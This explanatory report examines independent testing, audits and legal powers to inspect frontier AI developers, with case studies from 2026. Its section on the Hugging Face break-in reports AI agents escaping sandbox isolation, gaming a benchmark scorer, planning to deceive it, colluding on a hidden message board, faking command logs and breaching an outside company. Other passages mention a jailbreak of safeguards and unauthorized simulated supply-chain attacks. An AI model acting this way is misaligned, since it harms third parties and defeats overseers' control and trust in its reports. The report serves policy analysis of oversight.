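# Independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI: requiring outside tests when they are needed

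## What it means to require an independent test or inspection

In an independent evaluation of artificial intelligence, people whom the company that built an AI model does not control test the model or examine the company. The companies that train models, usually called developers, also run their own tests. They know their models best, but they have a product to sell, and much of the information an outsider would need to check their claims is confidential. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington, uses "third-party assessment" as the general term for this outside work.

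Anyone can test an AI product that is already on sale, but deeper examination has mostly depended on the developer's consent, which is unusual for a technology with serious risks. American officials crash-test cars, publish the results and set safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the government. A law can remove the need for consent by giving a regulator the power to order a test or send in inspectors.

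### Testing a model, auditing a company, inspecting its premises

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people in the field treat "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" as interchangeable and then expect different things from the same exercise. The differences matter for a legal power because each activity needs a different kind of access and expert.

An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, evaluated Mythos, a model that the developer Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute tested it on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Mythos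 could complete the attack with some reliability. This result shows the model's ability, but not whether it would do the same for any stranger who asked. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing center, tests both whether models can answer and whether they will. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that models got about half the questions right and usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

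An audit checks whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. One of Bogen's examples is verifying that a firm has set up the risk management system that the European Union's AI Act requires. An auditor doing this would read the firm's policies, ask for records of their use and interview the staff who are supposed to follow them, perhaps without running the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at more than two dozen organizations, proposes that audits cover the whole company, including its information security and the models that only its own staff use. It also points out that audits need a meaningful standard, and such standards for AI are still young.

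An inspection is an examination, by or for a regulator, of a company's premises, systems, records and staff. An inspector has legal authority to look for things the company has not offered, whereas an auditor, at least in a modest audit, relies heavily on what the company supplies. Inspectors at an AI company might ask for the log of everyone who had copied the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or for the internal messages from the week before a release. The closest equivalent in American federal law may be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government gather information from companies through testimony or by "inspecting their books, records and properties". Ball and Frazier explain that this power is meant to find weak points in the supply chains that matter for war and emergencies, and they doubt that the Act could force a developer to hand over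 a model.

Across these categories, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes outsiders who generate facts, for instance by running a test for dangerous abilities, from outsiders who analyze existing evidence, as the evaluator METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers treat the two jobs as one. Buck also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts needed to judge risk, with the company reporting the rest. If so, a regulator who orders one test may learn one fact and still depend on the company for most of the others.

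Independence also comes in degrees. Bogen looks at who chooses the systems to be examined, who decides what questions the outsider may ask, and who controls disclosure of the findings. A government institute is a third party in the sense that the developer doesn't own or direct it, but it can still be quite dependent if the developer sets all three terms by contract.

### From voluntary testing to evaluators inside the company

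The table lists five ways governments can arrange outside scrutiny, roughly from the least binding to the most intrusive.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | An agreement between developer and tester, often ahead of a release | Yes |
| Scheduled audit | A date, such as once a year | No, where the law requires the audit |
| As-needed test | A regulator's order, for a specific reason such as an accident | No |
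| Approval before release | The developer's plan to release a model | Only by not releasing it |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing in particular: they are there all the time | No, where the law requires their presence |

The order at the top is debatable, because embedded evaluators who may only watch and report constrain a company less than an official who can block a release.

Voluntary testing can be surprisingly thorough. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that developers frequently give government testers versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, so that the testers can see what it is able to do. But voluntary testing cannot catch a developer who doesn't take part, or who submits one model and doesn't disclose another. Brundage and colleagues note that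 even a willing developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They also worry that it is unfair if only some companies take part, because the careful ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the weakest.

A scheduled audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority over safety decisions and whether staff follow the written procedures. It also covers companies that have had no visible trouble. But its conclusions can become misleading before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits keep changing. A company that knows the date can also prepare for the audit.

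An as-needed test starts from an event or a finding, called the trigger. An employee may report that the company ignored a warning, or a model may break into a system it was not authorized to access. The regulator can then focus the test on whether the model can do it again and whether the company's fix works. A fixed schedule would not have produced that test at that moment. But as-needed testing misses dangers that give no sign, as well as those whose signs only the company sees and doesn't report. The power to order tests is therefore limited by the quality and supply of incident reports and complaints. In many cases, some harm will already have happened by the time a test is ordered.

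Approval before release is the only arrangement here that keeps a model from the public until someone outside the company agrees to its release. It can keep a dangerous ability from reaching the public if tests reveal it in advance. It comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, which Brundage and colleagues stress can arise from a model that no customer ever uses. It also can't catch problems that users discover only after release. Harmless models must wait for approval too. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that government tests before release would slow American developers against foreign rivals and might help them shut out open-source competitors.

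Embedded evaluators are best placed to see what happens between releases, including training decisions, internal use, and small changes that add up. But they take up a lot of scarce expertise, and people who share an office with the staff they are watching may come to see things the staff's way. Even constant presence doesn't guarantee that they see everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

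As-needed testing lets a government give a regulator the power to compel a test without requiring every developer to undergo one. Other arrangements tend to combine these two decisions, which is why as-needed testing is a separate option rather than a midpoint between an audit and an approval system. Unlike voluntary testing, it still works when a developer would rather refuse, which may be exactly when a test is most useful. It also avoids the delay that an approval system imposes on developers who have given no cause for concern.

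The drawback is that somebody has to judge which reasons justify a test, and a regulator that lacks technical staff or political support may never use the power. Brundage and colleagues think the prospect of independent review may push companies to invest in stronger safeguards earlier. An unused power to require tests could have the same effect, though presumably a weaker one than a test with a set date. Governments can also combine arrangements. Brundage and colleagues favor using periodic deep assessments, reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring together.

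### Singling out AI by use or by capability

Any power to require outside tests or inspections has to specify which AI systems it covers, since nobody proposes to inspect every program that uses machine learning. Lawmakers have two main ways to do this.

The EU's AI Act defines "high-risk" mostly by use. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose on the law's list, such as hiring, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. A fairly simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a far more capable general chatbot is not, unless someone puts it to a listed use.

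The alternative is to define the class by capability. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks, meaning standardized tests, is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. They prefer capability to computing power or research spending as the measure because it bears more directly on risk. The EU also has a class of this type, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", in the same Act as its list of high-risk uses.

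The choice changes the purpose of a test. An evaluator of a hiring system wants to know whether it makes more mistakes about some applicants than others in the setting where an employer will use it. An evaluator of a frontier model wants to know the worst that a determined user could get it to do, or that it might do unprompted, in settings nobody has listed. The triggers for an as-needed test therefore differ too, such as a run of complaints from rejected applicants for the hiring system and a new hacking ability for the frontier model.

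Audits of frontier developers and checks on specific uses of AI can't replace each other. Brundage and colleagues argue for starting with frontier developers because a safety improvement there carries over to the many products built on the same model, and because an audit of a company that uses the model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself. They accept that users such as hospitals would still need checks specific to their own use.

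### Government testing by agreement, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. The United States created its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. President Biden had also made testing mandatory through a 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, but Ball and Frazier note that President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

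In June 2025 the American institute lost the word "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Much of the work stayed recognizable. The Department of Commerce told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the center the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". (By October 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

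The politics of AI testing changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic shared the model with 50 organizations so that they could repair their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access, and describes the government's turn toward testing as a sharp reversal. On May 5, NIST announced new agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

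Ball and Frazier, writing the same day, thought the president probably could not have ordered the companies to submit. They examined three statutes a president might invoke and found that none clearly fit. They suggested instead that developers let CAISI test models with new abilities for two or three weeks before general release, partly because they thought a working voluntary system was the most likely way to prevent a mandatory one.

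President Trump called off a signing event for the administration's own order planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, PBS reported, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to work with developers on a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability rather than their general performance. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

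Officials finalized the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had already called the voluntary framework a "de facto" licensing system.

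## What voluntary outside testing has achieved and where it stops

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about unreleased AI models through access that developers granted voluntarily. This access has produced useful results, and any legal power to order tests has to improve on them. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The British institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

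### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The 32-step corporate attack that Anthropic's Mythos completed in spring 2026 took place on one of these, a small and weakly defended network named The Last Ones. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model.

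AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path deliberately left for a model to find, and it follows many of the practices security professionals recommend.

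AISI ran three OpenAI models on it and published the results on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

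The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. The network had good security, but nobody was defending it during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had planned.

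AISI also concluded that its results supported rating both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, "High", and said before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could not rule out Critical for that model. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch in mid-November, a few days after AISI had tested a pre-release version.

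That is useful confirmation from people with nothing to sell. But the testers and the developer agreed, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if AISI thought a model was Critical and the developer disagreed. The public didn't get the results until about two weeks after the launch. All three models also came from one company, although AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

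Another voluntary test suggests how much results depend on the choice of task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. On the challenges that Irregular classed as hard, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. That improvement is large, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven.

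Nor does voluntary testing produce only results that developers like. In September, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on.)

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence of this arrangement's limits comes from an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

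METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the agents' behavior. Perhaps 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be exploited. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that a shared internal store of software packages contained traces of other agents' activity, and on July 8 one agent began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

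Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there, with clues about how the scorer worked. The next day they used malicious datasets to get into Hugging Face's servers and run their own code. About 700 agents took part, and many recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

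Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI models' access on July 13. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until at least a week after the trouble started. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. There had also been earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior, because agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment.

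### Six days at OpenAI's offices

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed beforehand on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Its own public presentation described two things outside the agreed scope: agents using unauthorized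 message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its infrastructure that continued after July 13.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not test an explanation of their behavior in the obvious way, by changing a detail and rerunning the situation. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets.

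OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

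The investigation still added a lot. The Decoder had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that many already believed their tasks were impossible. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed their reason to attack. OpenAI also gave more access than its agreement required. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report as a result. METR regards the exercise as an excellent precedent.

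It is a precedent for studying the agents, but hardly at all for examining the company. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26, and METR had not seen it beforehand. The report describes OpenAI's remedies, including tighter network controls, monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralized incident response. No outsider had the job of checking whether these remedies would work. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists matters that the company still had not disclosed.

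### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, but the break-in didn't trigger this duty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The known damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems and credentials, and the agents were still formally taking an evaluation during the attack.

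Excluding evaluations from the definition makes sense when a model misbehaves inside a sealed test, because such tests are often meant to provoke bad behavior, but it makes much less sense once the model has escaped the test. If a regulator's power to order an investigation had depended on the same definition, the regulator could not have ordered one here, and the outside inquiry would still have needed OpenAI's invitation.

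### Who sets the terms

METR's terms were better than most evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field around the start of 2026 and found that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Regulators and the public rarely see what the contracts say about scope, access or publication.

Outside evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model before launch, and often have only days. Developers can make that time less useful by updating the model partway through, which can invalidate earlier results, or by setting usage limits so low that evaluators can run only a fraction of their planned tests.

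Outside evaluations usually focus on the model, particularly its capabilities. Brundage and colleagues found much less outside work on whether safeguards are good enough for a defined threat, and they knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Evaluators typically can't see systems that a company uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these internal systems, so a program that only tested products before release could have missed it.

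Publication also depends on the contract. Developers often describe outside tests briefly in a system card, the document they issue alongside a model, and may leave out the method or even the evaluator's name. Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without saying who did it. Some details should stay secret, such as those that would help someone build a weapon, but Brundage and colleagues think such reasons fall far short of explaining all the omissions.

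They also worry that developers can influence evaluators in a subtler way, because an evaluator who needs access to the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. METR is unusually frank about this. Its investigators write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything, but investigators shouldn't have to weigh a finding against their chances of future access.

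Developers have reasons to keep some control over outside testing. Goyal and colleagues, who mainly study how much access auditors need, note that companies fear exposing trade secrets and private data, and that even ordinary querying can help someone copy a model or get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led body, has issued an initial statement of best practices for assessments, which Brundage and colleagues consider a promising early step. Such voluntary practices can improve contracts for outside testing, but companies can still decline to sign them.

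Some developers now want governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments. That wording leaves open whether a government could order a test that a developer had refused.

### What a legal power would change

A regulator with broad enough powers could have opened the Hugging Face investigation on its own authority and chosen the questions. It could have started with the message boards in May, followed the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure past July 13, and had someone test the fixes. It would still have had to protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but the regulator, not the company under investigation, would have had the final say on redactions. Its investigators would not have needed to worry about being invited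 back. A private evaluator that sometimes tests for the regulator and sometimes by agreement with the developer would still have some reason to worry about that.

The main model is a less clear case. A regulator might have ordered OpenAI to restore it for supervised experiments. But there are good reasons to keep a model out of use after it has broken into another company, and the regulator might well have decided against such an order.

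Legal authority would not have reduced the amount of evidence. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read. METR's team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and might conceivably have lied. A regulator could reduce the risk of lying by using another company's model, but it would still depend on unreliable software to find the important passages.

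In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the entries that show which commands they ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector with a warrant would face the same uncertainty, because they would get the same transcripts.

A regulator also can't order a test that nobody has built. Zero Energy took five months and a specialist firm to build, and two models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. Testing by a public body isn't automatically safe either, so a government that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities has to contain them. AISI has published a report on agents' unsanctioned behavior during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and in October it described security changes to its testing environment and the work that remained.

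METR also had OpenAI's cooperation. Nine of the company's researchers talked to the investigators in some depth, and the company supplied data that nobody had known to request at the start. A company under a legal order may bring in its lawyers and hand over only what the order lists. An order that fixed the datasets on the first day would have left METR with only the 285 transcripts. A legal power to demand data would work better if it let investigators request more as they learn what is missing.

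## Deciding whether to require testing by law

A legal power would have let a regulator investigate the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for OpenAI's invitation. Such a power also has costs. It can delay useful products, favor companies that can afford the paperwork, and give officials a weapon against companies they dislike. The case for accepting these costs rests on five claims:

1. Developers gain from favorable test results.
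2. The facts that could correct a wrong result are confidential, so publication alone can't settle a dispute.
3. Much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
4. A developer can refuse voluntary access, and has most reason to refuse when the results would be bad.
5. Governments without a testing law intervene anyway, by improvised means.

### Self-interest, secrecy and harm to outsiders

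Companies have a poor record of checking themselves when money is at stake. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, and add that AI testers have great freedom to choose their methods. A team that spends a day trying to get around a model's safeguards will probably report fewer weaknesses than a team that spends a month.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council and was the White House "AI czar" until March, thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers enough (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His view has some support, since developers do sometimes publish unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it rated its own model Critical. But competition can also weaken that discipline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario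 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". Self-interest is therefore a good reason to let someone check a developer's results. It doesn't show that most of those results are wrong, so it supports a power to check them more strongly than a duty to repeat every test.

Secrecy makes the problem harder to solve through publication requirements. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with a barebones document written in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Lawmakers could ask for better documents, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could then see what the public version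 left out. But a complete and sincere report can still be wrong, and a regulator can discover that only by examining the underlying records or running the model.

AI testing differs from an ordinary quality check because AI can harm outsiders. Hugging Face had not bought the model that broke into its servers, so it could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier. But many products can hurt bystanders without facing compulsory outside tests, so this is a strong argument for requiring tests only where the possible harm is very large. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their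 tech is safe*, that such fears were "becoming a panic". Lawmakers don't have to settle that dispute before creating a power to require tests of only the most capable models, and only when there is a reason.

Voluntary testing leaves developers free to refuse, although the leading American ones cooperate. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and several of their leaders want more regulation. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, argues in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that a company can walk away from a voluntary arrangement at any time. Amodei makes a similar argument, quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026): "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Developers can also refuse in part. OpenAI let METR's investigators in but excluded its training methods and planned fixes from their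 investigation. A mandate would add little when a developer willingly gives full access, but much more when it withholds only the part in question.

### The order against Fable

In June 2026 the American government had no clear power to order a test of Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, and instead issued an order that took the model away from every customer.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's own teams and outside testers, including the American government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of harmful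 tasks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive, received on June 12, that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern.

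The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Sexton, the warning reached officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

Anthropic then tested other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, although Cybersecurity Dive notes that a coalition of leading security experts also argued that weaker models had the same issue. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest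 AI models*, a senior administration official gave a different kind of reason for the controls, blaming the company's response to the problem and saying that dealing with it had created a lack of trust.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests. Customers regained access to Fable on July 1.

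People who disagree about much else disliked how this was done. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the order was justified but calls it a de facto licensing regime without due process. The libertarian think tank Cato compares it to an informal evaluation process and wants stable rules that companies can know in advance. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the country had "no neutral way to settle" the dispute.

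The episode is good evidence that the government can intervene even without a testing law. If a regulator had been able to order tests as needed, Amazon's report would have been a natural reason to order one. The regulator could have asked whether the technique let people do anything with Fable that they couldn't already do with weaker models, and it might have had an answer within days, while customers kept their access.

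But the government had already tested Fable's safeguards before launch and still issued the order. Officials also had no rule about which findings justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Testing the model could not have resolved a complaint about the company's attitude. A new testing law also would not stop a president from using export controls unless Congress limited that use.

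### False assurance and delay

The tests may not be good enough for the law to rely on. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensing private verifiers and supports compulsory verification, concedes that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. A pass from a government body could then make customers and officials less careful than they would be without a test.

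Hadfield replies that a mandate would draw money and talent into building the missing science. Bullock makes a similar point about government expertise, which takes too long to build if work starts only in an emergency. These are good reasons to begin, but they don't make the early results more reliable. The objection is a serious problem for any scheme in which an official certifies a model as safe. It is less serious for an order to answer a narrow question, such as whether a reported technique still works after the developer's fix, because existing methods can often answer that.

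Even good tests can take too long. Sexton wants mandatory vetting but admits that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. In a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, Khan objects that developers would then be most likely to release models without evaluation when the agency was busiest, and suggests giving the agency a time-limited extension instead of permitting release automatically.

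Whether a late test should hold up a release depends on whether it would be worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one. If a model is only slightly better than one already on sale, a late test should probably not delay it. If a model has a new and dangerous ability, extending the wait is much safer. Soder and Oueslati argue that the fees are minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. That is plausible, but a developer may lose more from waiting for weeks while a competitor is selling.

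### Incumbents and regulatory capture

Sacks's best-known objection is that mandatory testing would help the companies asking for it. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. Sacks called this "regulatory capture". He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

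The arithmetic supports his argument. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, and a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The usual response is to exempt small companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, put its reporting duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An exemption helps only if its threshold stays at a sensible level. When Anthropic circulated its own bill in October, Sacks complained that its threshold of 10^25 training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Even a high threshold is what Khan calls a "tollbooth" for a startup about to cross it.

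Soder and Oueslati expect the opposite effect for companies that build on other people's models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a startup usually has to accept a large developer's model without them, and it could learn something about what it was buying from independent test results. That benefit is real, but it goes to different firms from the ones Sacks is worried about. As-needed testing would ease his concern somewhat, because a small developer would pay nothing until something triggered a test.

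Sacks's suspicion about Anthropic's motives fits Anthropic's own bill less well. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the leaked draft let evaluators certify themselves and set no standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. A developer that wanted to burden its competitors with compliance costs would probably not have asked for such cheap audits. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the government had singled it out. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

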